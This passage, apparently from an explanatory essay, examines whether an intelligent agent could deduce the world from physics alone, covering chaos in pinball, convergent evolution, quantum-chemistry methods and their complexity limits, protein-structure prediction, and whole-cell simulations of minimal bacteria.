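δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ measures how quickly nearby histories separate. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely therefore extends a forecast by only a fixed amount of time, ln(1,000)/λ, however long the forecast already was.

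Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example with three round bumpers on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres and is at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d. It then hits the curved bumper at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so by the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next bumper, the error is at least

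(2L/R) × d = 5d.

An error in the ball's position the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹² over 12 bounces, to about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so the agent can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces.

Heninger partly attributes the atomic limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which restricts how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. For an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre per second, that principle alone would permit errors more than ten million times smaller than an atom. Heat and the unevenness of surfaces made of atoms would limit precision well before the uncertainty principle did. Even if engineers could remove those problems, they could predict only about ten more bounces.

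Errors grow in the same way when an agent tries to calculate the past. Even if it knew the ball's present position to within an atom's width, it could not work backwards through many bounces. It could, however, watch a video of the game if someone had recorded it. Biologists likewise reconstruct evolution from fossils and the DNA of living species, which are records of what happened.

Chaos limits exact prediction more than it limits competence. Heninger observes that skilled pinball players catch the ball and aim it up ramps, where its path is predictable. One commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually means avoiding the unpredictable parts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to apply equally well to humans, who still make plans that work. AI Impacts notes that an agent can often predict the statistics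 of a chaotic system even when it can't predict the details. For example, we can predict that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though we can't forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next July.

### What an agent could deduce about life

Evolution has statistics of this kind too. In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. Sharks, dolphins and extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all evolved streamlined bodies, because water slows every fast swimmer in much the same way. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells. An agent that knew fluid dynamics and optics might have predicted both. It would have had more trouble predicting how the eye is wired. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind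 spot, while in octopuses they run behind.

Koonin reports that even the standard genetic code has undergone some of the same changes independently in different groups of organisms. These changes mostly affect stop signals or rare amino acids, and mostly occur in small genomes, where a change disrupts fewer proteins.

To see how far this kind of convergence might go, Omachi and colleagues simulated 100,000 evolutions that started from random codes and selected for error tolerance. The codes that matched the real one's tolerance fell into four families, only one of which includes the real code. Up to 30% ended up in a family that contains just 3% of all codes with that tolerance, because their early steps had determined which family they would reach. If the code evolved this way, an agent could predict that it would tolerate errors well, but not which family it would belong to.

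Convergence among real organisms is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because all known life shares a common ancestor. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, inherited some of the same genes for building eyes. Nobody has an unrelated tree of life in which to check which features would appear again.

Some features of life may follow from logic more than from chemistry. In a 1948 lecture, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine that carries a complete description of itself seems to need a description that includes the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. His machine has a constructor that can build anything from a description, a copier that can duplicate any description without interpreting it, and a controller.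 Given a description of these three parts, the constructor builds a new set, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, so the description never has to describe itself. If the description changes by accident, later copies inherit the change, so such machines could evolve.

Cells turned out to use their DNA in both ways, copying it without interpreting it when they divide and reading it to make proteins. Von Neumann already knew some biology, including that organisms have genes, and he compared his description to a gene. He also showed only that this arrangement would work, and simpler ones may exist. For example, a molecule that acts directly as a template for its own copy needs no separate constructor.

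## How well can atoms, molecules and materials be calculated from quantum mechanics?

Even when the laws of physics settle a fact, an agent still has to work out what they imply. Hydrogen takes a short calculation because it has only one electron. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to "equations that are too complex to be solved". O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021) quote this remark at the start of *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*, which studies how complex those equations are.

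The central one is the Schrödinger equation,

Ĥψ = Eψ.

The wavefunction ψ assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. Ĥ is an operation that adds up the energy of the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei and the repulsion between each pair of electrons. For certain wavefunctions, this operation multiplies ψ by a number E, which is an energy the system can have. The lowest E is the ground-state energy. Chemists compare these energies for different positions of the nuclei to find a molecule's shape and whether a reaction releases heat.

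The repulsion between electrons makes the equation hard to solve, because each electron's behaviour depends on where all the others are. On a grid with K points in each direction, a wavefunction for one electron needs K³ numbers, one for each point. For two electrons it needs a number for each pair of positions, or K³ × K³, and for N electrons it needs K^(3N). titotal, who disputed the claim about the falling apple, gives the example of salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons in total, so even a crude grid with 10 points in each direction requires 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these numbers are duplicates because electrons are interchangeable, but the rest would still be far too many to store. On this grid, each extra electron multiplies the count by 1,000, so a memory a million times larger would have room for only two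 more.

### Cheaper methods

An ab initio calculation starts from the laws of quantum mechanics and uses no parameters fitted to measurements of the system. For anything larger than a very small molecule, it needs approximations.

The most popular approach is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point. On the grid above, this takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. Physicists proved in the 1960s that the density is enough, in principle, to determine the ground-state energy. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, write the energy as

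E₀ = min over ρ of { ∫V(r)ρ(r)dr + F[ρ] },

where ρ is the density and V describes the pull of the nuclei. F is a functional, a rule that turns a whole function into a single number, and it is the same for every atom, molecule and material. Unfortunately, nobody knows a practical formula for it. Chemists approximate its most difficult part, the exchange-correlation functional, and have invented hundreds of ways to do so. Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete (2013), in *The computational complexity of density functional theory*, therefore call DFT only "semi" ab initio. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform gas with the same density. The cost of such calculations grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of electrons.

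The GW method calculates the energy needed to add an electron to a material or remove one. It accounts for how the other electrons move to partly screen the added or missing charge. A GW calculation usually starts from a DFT result, and the computation required grows as N⁴.

Coupled cluster methods build the wavefunction from a simple state in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others. They then add corrections for pairs of electrons that avoid each other, then for triples and so on. With all the corrections the answer is exact, but the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the molecule. A popular compromise called CCSD(T) estimates the effect of triples and stops there. Its computing time grows as N⁷, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the time by 128. Chemists aim for "chemical accuracy", an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol).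 An error of that size in the energy barrier to a reaction changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about five. CCSD(T) often achieves this accuracy, but Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling*, point out that this isn't guaranteed.

### titotal's band-gap problem

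A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. titotal asked how long an AI would need to calculate the band gap of any new material to within 1%, given its chemical make-up and crystal structure.

If a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, and the time grows as N³, then 10,000 electrons take 100³ minutes, or about two years. titotal assumes that GW takes N times as long as LDA, so 100 electrons take 100 minutes. GW time then grows as N⁴, so 10,000 electrons take 100 × 100⁴ = 10¹⁰ minutes, or about 19,000 years.

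These figures are rough because the powers of N leave out other differences between real programs. More hardware helps much more here than with the full wavefunction. If the work divided perfectly, a computer a million times as powerful would finish the 19,000-year calculation in a week. A perfect crystal repeats a small unit, so physicists often need to model far fewer than 10,000 electrons, although impurities and defects require larger calculations.

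Accuracy is a more serious problem. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, LDA often got band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. The full GW method did much better, but was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that no existing method could guarantee an error within 1% in any practical amount of time. Even with an exact solution, someone would need to know the temperature, pressure and impurities of a particular lump of silicon to calculate its band gap.

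Band-gap calculations have since improved. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared gaps calculated by several methods with measured ones. They confirmed that GW calculations repeated until the result stops changing give gaps about 15% too large, mainly because they neglect the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves. Including that attraction halved the average error, from 0.60 to 0.30 electronvolts, across the 94 materials that every method covered. The popular DFT functional HSE06 had an average error of 0.82 electronvolts on the same materials.

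For diamond, the best method gave a gap of 5.64 electronvolts, within 3% of the measured 5.5, but this was partly luck. The calculation ignores the atoms' vibrations, which would lower the gap by about 0.4 electronvolts, but another approximation happens to lower it by nearly as much. The calculations also used measured crystal structures, so they were not predictions from the laws alone. Großmann and colleagues used several million processor hours in total and obtained results with the best method for only 101 materials, none with more than six atoms in its repeating unit.

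Still, the best method was accurate enough to reveal questionable measurements. The reference data listed a gap of 5.5 electronvolts for beryllium selenide, but the calculation gave 3.98. Another experiment had found 3.8, and the 5.5 figure seems to describe a different kind of transition. For scandium nitride, the calculation gave 1.29 electronvolts, while older experiments had found about 0.9. A newer experiment, probably on a cleaner sample, found 1.1.

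### Learned functionals and neural potentials

Some readers told titotal that a superintelligence would find better approximations than physicists have. titotal replied that nobody could be sure of this, because mathematics limits how accurate a calculation can be in a given time. titotal also doubted that machine learning would add much accuracy, since most models were trained on DFT results and so could not improve on them.

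Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, avoided that limit by training a neural network called Skala on better calculations. Skala serves as the exchange-correlation functional in DFT. They trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they calculated with methods about as accurate as CCSD(T). On a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, its weighted average error was 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best of the more computationally demanding functionals in their comparison. Skala's computing time still grows only as N³. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) describes how researchers have since added it to CP2K, a program for simulating molecules, liquids and solids.

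Skala is less accurate on kinds of chemistry missing from its training data. In one test, it predicted the energy needed to break each of 200 small molecules into atoms. Its average error was 0.92 kcal/mol for 183 of them. A single simple starting state describes the electrons in the other 17 poorly, and the training data had no such molecules. The overall average error of 1.23 kcal/mol implies an average error of about 4.6 kcal/mol for those 17. On the relative energies of different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, Skala's error was 8.16 kcal/mol, compared with 2.40 kcal/mol for B3LYP, an older functional.

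Skala also learned some physics that its designers had not built in. Electrons avoid each other, which makes them move faster and should therefore increase their kinetic energy. When Luise and colleagues trained Skala only on the energies needed to break molecules apart, it largely violated this rule. After training on the full range of data, it obeyed the rule for all the atoms they checked.

A neural potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their positions, without modeling the electrons. This is fast enough for simulations with many thousands of atoms. But as Luise and colleagues note, a potential trained on DFT results inherits the errors of DFT. Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations for training such models, uses ωB97M-V, the functional with the error of 3.23 kcal/mol in the comparison above. A potential that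 reproduced these calculations perfectly would have the same error. Retraining a potential on a smaller set of coupled cluster results can reduce this error. ANI-1ccx, a potential retrained this way in 2019, came close to coupled cluster accuracy on tests of reaction energies.

In another online debate, the head of a company that tries to build structures atom by atom argued that this approach fails where nobody has reliable data. The company's fast simulations had made very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. The accurate methods were too slow to produce training data, and without measurements nobody could tell which approximations to trust. An opponent answered that a superintelligence might notice patterns in existing data that people had missed, invent better algorithms or find special cases that are easier to calculate. An agent can also check some calculations without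 a laboratory, by adding further coupled cluster corrections until the answer stops changing. But each correction takes far more computation than the last, so this check becomes impractical for larger systems.

### Predictions that came before the measurements

Agreement with known measurements is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because researchers can choose the method that gives the right answer. One early successful prediction was the shape of methylene, a molecule of one carbon and two hydrogen atoms. Gerhard Herzberg, a leading expert on molecular spectra, had interpreted its spectrum to mean that the molecule was straight. In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer calculated that it was bent, with an angle of about 135 degrees. New experiments soon put the angle at about 136 degrees.

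Hydrogen-rich superconductors are a more recent example. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below a certain temperature. In 2014 researchers in China calculated that, at about two million times atmospheric pressure, a compound with three hydrogen atoms per sulphur atom would superconduct at 191 to 204 kelvin, far above the record at the time. The next year, experimenters in Germany compressed hydrogen sulphide and found superconductivity at 203 kelvin, and later work identified the predicted compound as the cause. In 2017 another group predicted that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct at 274 to 286 kelvin. Experimenters then measured about 250 to 260 kelvin, at somewhat lower pressures.

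These predictions guided experimenters in what to make, but they did not come from the laws alone. The theorists had to choose a value for the strength of the repulsion between electrons, and they took it from the range that works for other superconductors. Famous successes also make the average prediction look better than it is. Luise and colleagues say that when researchers screen new molecules and materials by simulation, a large fraction of the candidates fail in the laboratory. Screening can still be worthwhile, because a rough calculation that rules out 90% of the candidates saves a lot of work.

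### What the hardness theorems prove

Complexity theory may seem to show that no amount of intelligence could remove these limits. A problem is in the class NP if an ordinary computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. QMA is the quantum version, where a quantum computer does the checking and the proposed solution can be a quantum state. The hardest problems in QMA are called QMA-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in QMA, and so for every problem in NP. Most experts think no such method exists, even for quantum computers.

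Schuch and Verstraete proved that finding the ground-state energy is QMA-complete for electrons on a grid where the magnetic field can differ from site to site. They also showed that an ordinary computer could solve this problem quickly if it had a fast way to calculate DFT's universal functional F. A fast and sufficiently accurate formula for F would therefore let ordinary computers solve every problem in QMA quickly, so such a formula is unlikely to exist.

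Chemists usually build a wavefunction out of a fixed list of simpler functions, called a basis. O'Gorman and colleagues proved that, even without magnetic fields, finding the lowest energy within a given basis is QMA-complete. But their proof encodes the hard problem in the choice of basis. Its examples contain no nuclei, and nothing would keep real electrons within the basis. In 2021 they left open whether the problem is still hard for ordinary nuclei at fixed positions and without a restriction to one basis. Leimkuhler and colleagues cite a more recent paper that claims to prove it is, if the nuclei can be in any arrangement.

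All these theorems are about the worst case. They imply that, if the experts are right, every fast method must fail on some inputs as systems grow, but they don't show that it will fail on water, diamond or a new drug. They also apply only when the allowed error shrinks as the system grows. Schuch and Verstraete note that much lower accuracy is usually enough, and O'Gorman and colleagues say that their result should not be read as a "categorical roadblock".

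Nature may not solve the hardest cases either. *Towards Analyzing Formic Acid Using Classical and Quantum Methods* (2026) raises the question of why we can expect nature to solve QMA-complete problems. Some materials never reach their lowest-energy state. In glass, for example, the atoms get stuck in a disordered arrangement even though a crystal would have less energy. An agent can predict the properties of a piece of glass without finding the lowest-energy state, but it needs to know how quickly the glass cooled, which is a contingent fact.

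### Hard cases in practice

In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined how well methods for ordinary computers perform on real chemistry. One version of coupled cluster uses the fact that electrons mostly affect their near neighbours. For chain-shaped hydrocarbons, the computation it required grew only in proportion to the length of the chain, while the error per carbon atom relative to experiment stayed constant. Materials with strongly interacting electrons were harder, but Lee and colleagues found no evidence that the computation needed for chemistry in general has to grow exponentially.

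A standard hard case is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (2025) called conventional methods inadequate for it. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026), Zhai, Li and colleagues calculated the ground-state energy of the usual model of the cluster on ordinary computers, with an estimated uncertainty of 1.25 kcal/mol. An earlier attempt with one of the same methods had an estimated error of about 63 kcal/mol.

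The cluster's electrons can arrange themselves in a vast number of ways. Zhai and colleagues succeeded because they realised that each important state is fairly simple, and that the main difficulty is finding the one with the lowest energy. They started from 78,750 guesses, discarded most of them with quick calculations, and used more accurate methods on the rest. Two very different methods then gave nearly the same energy. Their success supports the view that a clever agent could find shortcuts that people have missed.

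However, Zhai and colleagues had to extrapolate to reach their final figure, and they have no formal theory for how large the error could be. At least two arrangements of the electrons' spins were too close in energy for them to say which was lower. The atoms' positions came from X-ray measurements, and the model leaves out many of the cluster's electrons. In more detailed models, calculations alone could not rule out one family of spin arrangements as the ground state, but an experiment on one of the iron atoms did rule it out.

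### What quantum computers could change

A quantum computer could store a wavefunction directly, because its basic units, qubits, obey the same laws as electrons. The FeMo-cofactor model would need 152 error-corrected qubits for its electrons, plus others to run the calculation. But even a quantum computer would not have a fast method for every molecule. *Position* (2026), which argues that quantum chemistry will come to depend on machine learning, and *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) both base this conclusion on the hardness theorems.

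The standard method on a quantum computer depends heavily on the starting guess. The computer prepares an approximate ground state and measures its energy. The chance of getting the true ground-state energy equals the square of the overlap between the approximate state and the true one. Lee and colleagues found that this chance was only about one in ten million for a simple guess at the FeMo-cofactor's state, so the computer would have to repeat the calculation about ten million times. The guesses that Zhai and colleagues found would need only a few repetitions, if any state within 1 kcal/mol of the lowest is good enough.

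With a good enough guess, a quantum computer can find the energy efficiently. *Physically-Motivated Guiding States for Local Hamiltonians* (2025) explains that the general version of this problem is as hard as anything a quantum computer can solve efficiently, so ordinary computers probably can't always solve it efficiently. *Barriers to dequantization of near-term molecular electronic structure methods* (Leimkuhler and Whaley, 2025) also proves, under widely held but unproven assumptions, that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum circuits designed for molecules. But Lee and colleagues argue that whatever makes a good guess easy to find in real chemistry may also make the energy easy to calculate without a quantum computer. For the FeMo-cofactor, Zhai and colleagues estimate that their calculation would take under a minute on a leading supercomputer at perfect efficiency,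 or about 23 hours for a stricter version without extrapolation. A recent estimate for a quantum computer is 8.6 hours.

Quantum computers might also help with ordinary molecules. Leimkuhler and colleagues designed an algorithm for which the required computation grows at best as about n^4.8, where n is the number of orbitals, the one-electron states used to describe the molecule. Ten times as many orbitals would then require about 63,000 times as much computation, compared with ten million times as much for CCSD(T). The algorithm also has a guaranteed limit on its error, assuming that the gap between the lowest energy and the next one doesn't shrink as the molecule grows. Calculations on chains of up to 64 amino acids support this assumption. The versions of coupled cluster that exploit the short reach of electrons' influence need much less computation than standard CCSD(T) for molecules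 like these, but introduce additional errors.

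## Can simulation be carried from molecules up to a living cell?

The quantum calculations described so far mostly deal with small groups of atoms, often at fixed positions. A bacterium contains billions of moving atoms and can take an hour or more to divide. Researchers therefore use a chain of models. They run a detailed model of a small piece of the cell, summarise its behaviour in a few numbers, and build a simpler model from those numbers. An agent that could calculate every number in the chain could simulate a living cell from quantum mechanics without measuring how the cell works, though it would still need the cell's genome. In practice, researchers measure most of the numbers rather than calculate them.

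### From electrons to moving atoms

Molecular dynamics moves every atom in tiny time steps according to the forces on it. A quantum calculation at each step would take too long, so most programs get the forces from a simple formula known as a force field. A typical one gives the energy as

E = Σ k(r − r₀)² + Σ [qᵢqⱼ/(4πε₀rᵢⱼ) + A/rᵢⱼ¹² − B/rᵢⱼ⁶] + terms for the angles and twists of bonds.

Each chemical bond acts like a spring with stiffness k and natural length r₀. Atoms that share no bond attract or repel each other according to their charges q. The constants A and B determine how strongly these atoms repel each other at very short range and attract each other slightly further apart. At each step, the program calculates the force on every atom, divides it by the atom's mass to get an acceleration, and moves the atom accordingly. Steps can't be much longer than two femtoseconds because a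 bond to a hydrogen atom vibrates about once every ten femtoseconds.

Many of the charges and spring stiffnesses in a force field come from quantum calculations on small molecules. Developers usually adjust other numbers until simulated liquids have the measured density and heat of evaporation, so the force field already contains some experimental results. An ordinary force field also leaves out electrons and treats bonds as springs that never break, so it can't simulate a chemical reaction. Neural potentials can, but they need more computation.

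One of the largest simulations of this kind modelled the crowded interior of a bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*. *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics in atomistic model* (2016) describes a cube 100 nanometres wide containing 103 million atoms. With the computers available, the researchers could simulate it for 20 nanoseconds, and smaller pieces of 12 million atoms for up to 140 nanoseconds.

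### Two ways to find a protein's shape

A simulation of a single small protein includes far fewer atoms, so it can cover much more time. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used Anton, a computer designed for molecular dynamics, to simulate 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids for between 100 microseconds and about a millisecond each. The chains repeatedly folded and unfolded, and their folded shapes closely matched the measured ones. This is close to deriving a shape from physics, although measurements had helped to tune the force field. The team also chose proteins that fold unusually fast, while many others take milliseconds, seconds or longer.

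AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, can predict a protein's shape in minutes without simulating how it folds. In a 2020 contest, the organisers gave teams the sequences of proteins whose newly measured structures were still secret. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures from the Protein Data Bank, which held roughly 170,000 that experimenters had measured over several decades. AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do less harm when the other changes to fit it, so positions that tend to change together are likely to be close together. DeepMind found that accuracy fell substantially when AlphaFold had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

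AlphaFold may still have learned some physics. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that it could pick out good candidate structures for a protein without being given any related sequences, as if it had learned an approximate energy formula. But in 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models, which also predict where small molecules attach to proteins. When they replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in place with ones that should not, the models often put the molecule in the same position anyway.

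AlphaFold shows that a protein's structure can be predicted without simulating how it folds, at least for most proteins that evolution has produced. But researchers used a huge collection of measurements to find this shortcut, so its success is only weak evidence that an agent could have found it from physics alone.

### Building a whole cell from beads

Coarse-graining reduces computation by replacing groups of atoms with single beads. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) uses it to model JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) created by removing nearly every gene its parent could live without. The bacterium has 493 genes on a chromosome of 543,000 base pairs and is about 400 nanometres across. The model uses the Martini force field, which represents up to four atoms and any attached hydrogens, or four water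 molecules, as one bead. Martini also smooths out the forces, and together these changes make simulations about a thousand times faster.

The model uses 561 million beads to represent more than six billion atoms. It includes 60,887 proteins in the cell's interior, 503 ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) and 1.3 million fat molecules in the outer membrane. Stevens and colleagues placed the ribosomes using electron microscope images of a real cell, and took the numbers of proteins and the mix of fats from measurements. Most of the protein shapes came from AlphaFold.

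In 2023 the model was only a starting arrangement, because the main software for such simulations could not yet handle it. Stevens and colleagues expected to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds in the foreseeable future, but warned that this would be too short for the cell's contents to settle, so the results would still depend on where the molecules started. Martini also can't simulate changes to certain parts of a protein's folded structure, and it has no chemical reactions, so the simulated cell could not feed or grow. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a newer model of the same cell at half the diameter, and so an eighth of the volume, to make it easier to compute.

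### What one division would cost

JCVI-syn3A divides about every 105 minutes, or 6,300 seconds. To cover this time in steps of two femtoseconds, an atom-by-atom simulation would need

6,300 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ steps.

With six billion atoms and 1,000 operations per atom per step, the total is about 2 × 10³¹ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about 600,000 years.

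Six billion atoms is about right for the later part of the cell cycle. Much of the water in Stevens and colleagues' model is outside the cell, and a sphere 400 nanometres across holds only about 3.4 billion atoms at the density of water, but the cell roughly doubles in volume before it divides. The figure of 1,000 operations per atom is probably too low. An atom in water has about 400 others within a nanometre. Even if the program calculates the force between each pair only once, it does about 200 calculations per atom, each with tens of operations. Ten thousand operations per atom would raise the time to six million years.

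El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the standard public ranking in late 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations per second. At 1,000 operations per atom, the simulation would take it more than 300,000 years. The largest AI data centres of 2026 have roughly the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips, or 10²¹ operations per second. They would take about 600 years, assuming that the simulation could run at a lower precision than molecular dynamics normally needs and that no time was lost on communication between chips.

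Adding chips eventually stops speeding up a simulation, because each step depends on the one before. Anton 3, a successor to the machine that folded the 12 proteins, takes about a microsecond per step for a small protein in water. Even if enough processors could handle a whole cell at that speed, 3 × 10¹⁸ steps would take 100,000 years. Martini's thousandfold saving would cut this to about a century. An agent would need a much faster kind of machine, or a way to avoid simulating most of the steps.

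### Reactions and diffusion

Most of those steps follow molecules as they jostle against water and each other without reacting. A reaction-diffusion model leaves out the jostling. It divides the cell into small cubes and keeps track of how many molecules of each kind are in each cube. If a cube of volume V contains n_A molecules of A and n_B of B, the chance that a pair reacts in a short time Δt is

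k × n_A × n_B × Δt / V,

where k is a rate constant. A molecule moves into a given neighbouring cube with probability DΔt/ℓ², where ℓ is the width of the cube and D is the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how quickly the molecule spreads out. With D at one square micrometre per second and cubes 10 nanometres wide, it makes each such jump about 10,000 times a second.

A reaction-diffusion model reduces the molecules' shapes, charges and movements to a rate constant, k, and a diffusion coefficient, D. An agent could try to calculate k from quantum mechanics and D from molecular dynamics, but researchers normally measure k, and often D. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* (2023) describes reaction-diffusion models and the Martini model as complementary. Reaction-diffusion models can cover a whole cell cycle because they neglect the detailed forces between molecules,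 while Martini includes those forces but covers much shorter times.

### Whole-cell models

A whole-cell model combines such methods to cover everything a cell is known to do. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes the first to include the function of every gene that biologists had identified in an organism, again *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. The model divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down proteins, and uses different mathematics for each. The program runs each process separately for one second of the cell's life, combines the results, and repeats this thousands of times.

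Karr and colleagues drew on more than 900 publications and over 1,900 measured parameters. Their simulated cells doubled in about the right time and had about the right chemical composition, but the team had used such data to train the model. When compared with independent measurements from another bacterium, *E. coli*, the model's chemical concentrations were within a factor of ten for all the chemicals in one collection and 70% of those in another. The team also had to reconcile contradictory measurements. One published figure for the cell's DNA mass was less than a third of what its chromosome must weigh. A later model of *E. coli* used more than 19,000 parameter values and covered only 43% of the bacterium's well-understood genes.

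In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) modelled a simpler, minimal cell with more than 7,000 reactions. They took most of the rate constants from experiments on related organisms and estimated the starting concentrations of small molecules mainly by scaling measurements from *E. coli*. They simulated the first 20 minutes of the cell cycle in three dimensions, and the whole cycle with a simpler model that treats the cell as a well-stirred mixture. In the well-stirred model, cells doubled their surface area in about 98 minutes on average, but 33 of the 207 simulated cells stopped growing because they ran out of a molecule they needed to take in sugar.

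This model, which depended on many earlier measurements, also successfully predicted a result that nobody had yet measured in the laboratory. According to JCVI, it predicted that restoring two genes missing from the minimal cell would shorten the time between divisions by about 13%. When a scientist there put the genes back, the time fell from 120 to 105 minutes, or about 12%.

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, then simulated the complete cell cycle in three dimensions, including division into two cells. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that they ran it 50 times, using about 15,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Each run took four to six days on two processors. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, says that the average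 length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real cell's. The model also reproduced the number of ribosomes and how long the cell's RNA messages last.

Some of this agreement comes from the inputs. In the simulated cell, two copying machines start at one point on the circular chromosome and work in opposite directions. Each copies 100 letters of DNA per second, a speed based on measurements in related bacteria, so copying all 543,000 letters must take about 45 minutes. Images of real cells also constrained how the simulated cell grew. The total time is still meaningful because it depends on many processes fitting together, but it is far from a prediction based on physics alone.

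### A force that does not exist

In the 2026 model, the two copies of the chromosome did not separate on their own after the cell made them, so the team pushed them apart with a force of about 12 piconewtons that had no basis in biology. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, looked for a real mechanism that could replace that force.

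They studied SMC complexes, protein machines that pull DNA into loops. If N machines each pull in v letters per second and stay attached for τ seconds, the loops cover roughly a fraction

Nvτ / L

of a chromosome with L letters. This can exceed 1 because it is only an estimate of how much DNA the machines could pull in. Maytin and colleagues tried 27 combinations of N, v and τ. The chromosomes generally separated when the fraction was above 1, with two exceptions. One combination succeeded at 0.92, and another failed at 1.29.

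In the simulation, the loops squeezed the DNA into a tight ball, but images of real cells showed DNA spread throughout the interior. To keep it spread out, the researchers temporarily made the simulated DNA three times as thick. They argue that this probably makes up for the short simulation time, since each two seconds of the cell's life included only microseconds of actual movement. But they acknowledge that it may instead be compensating for physics missing from the model, such as the repulsion between negatively charged strands of DNA. Without the images, they would have had much less reason to suspect a problem.

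### Virtual cells that learn from data

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict how a cell responds to a change, without modelling each reaction. Researchers often call such a network a virtual cell. A common test is to predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes when experimenters switch one or two genes on or off.

In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods for predicting the effects of changing genes. One simple method predicted the effect of changing two genes together by adding up the effects measured for each gene separately, and none of the seven models did better. Adding can't predict when two genes enhance or cancel each other's effects, but the deep-learning models also predicted this poorly. For genes whose effects were not in the training data, the models did not consistently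 beat a simple linear formula or the average response in that data.

Researchers at the company Shift Bioscience replied later that year that common scoring methods for these tests reward a model for predicting the average. When they gave more weight to the genes that respond, they found that several deep-learning models beat uninformative methods. Better data may also help. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its 2025 model State on more than 100 million cells whose genes or surroundings experimenters had altered. Even if such models become very accurate, they will provide little evidence about derivation from first principles, because they learn from large numbers of experiments on cells.

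### More is different

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson argued that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't enable scientists to reconstruct the world from them. He accepted that cells obey chemistry and that chemistry obeys physics, but he claimed that understanding larger systems requires new concepts, and that finding these takes as much creativity as finding the fundamental laws did.

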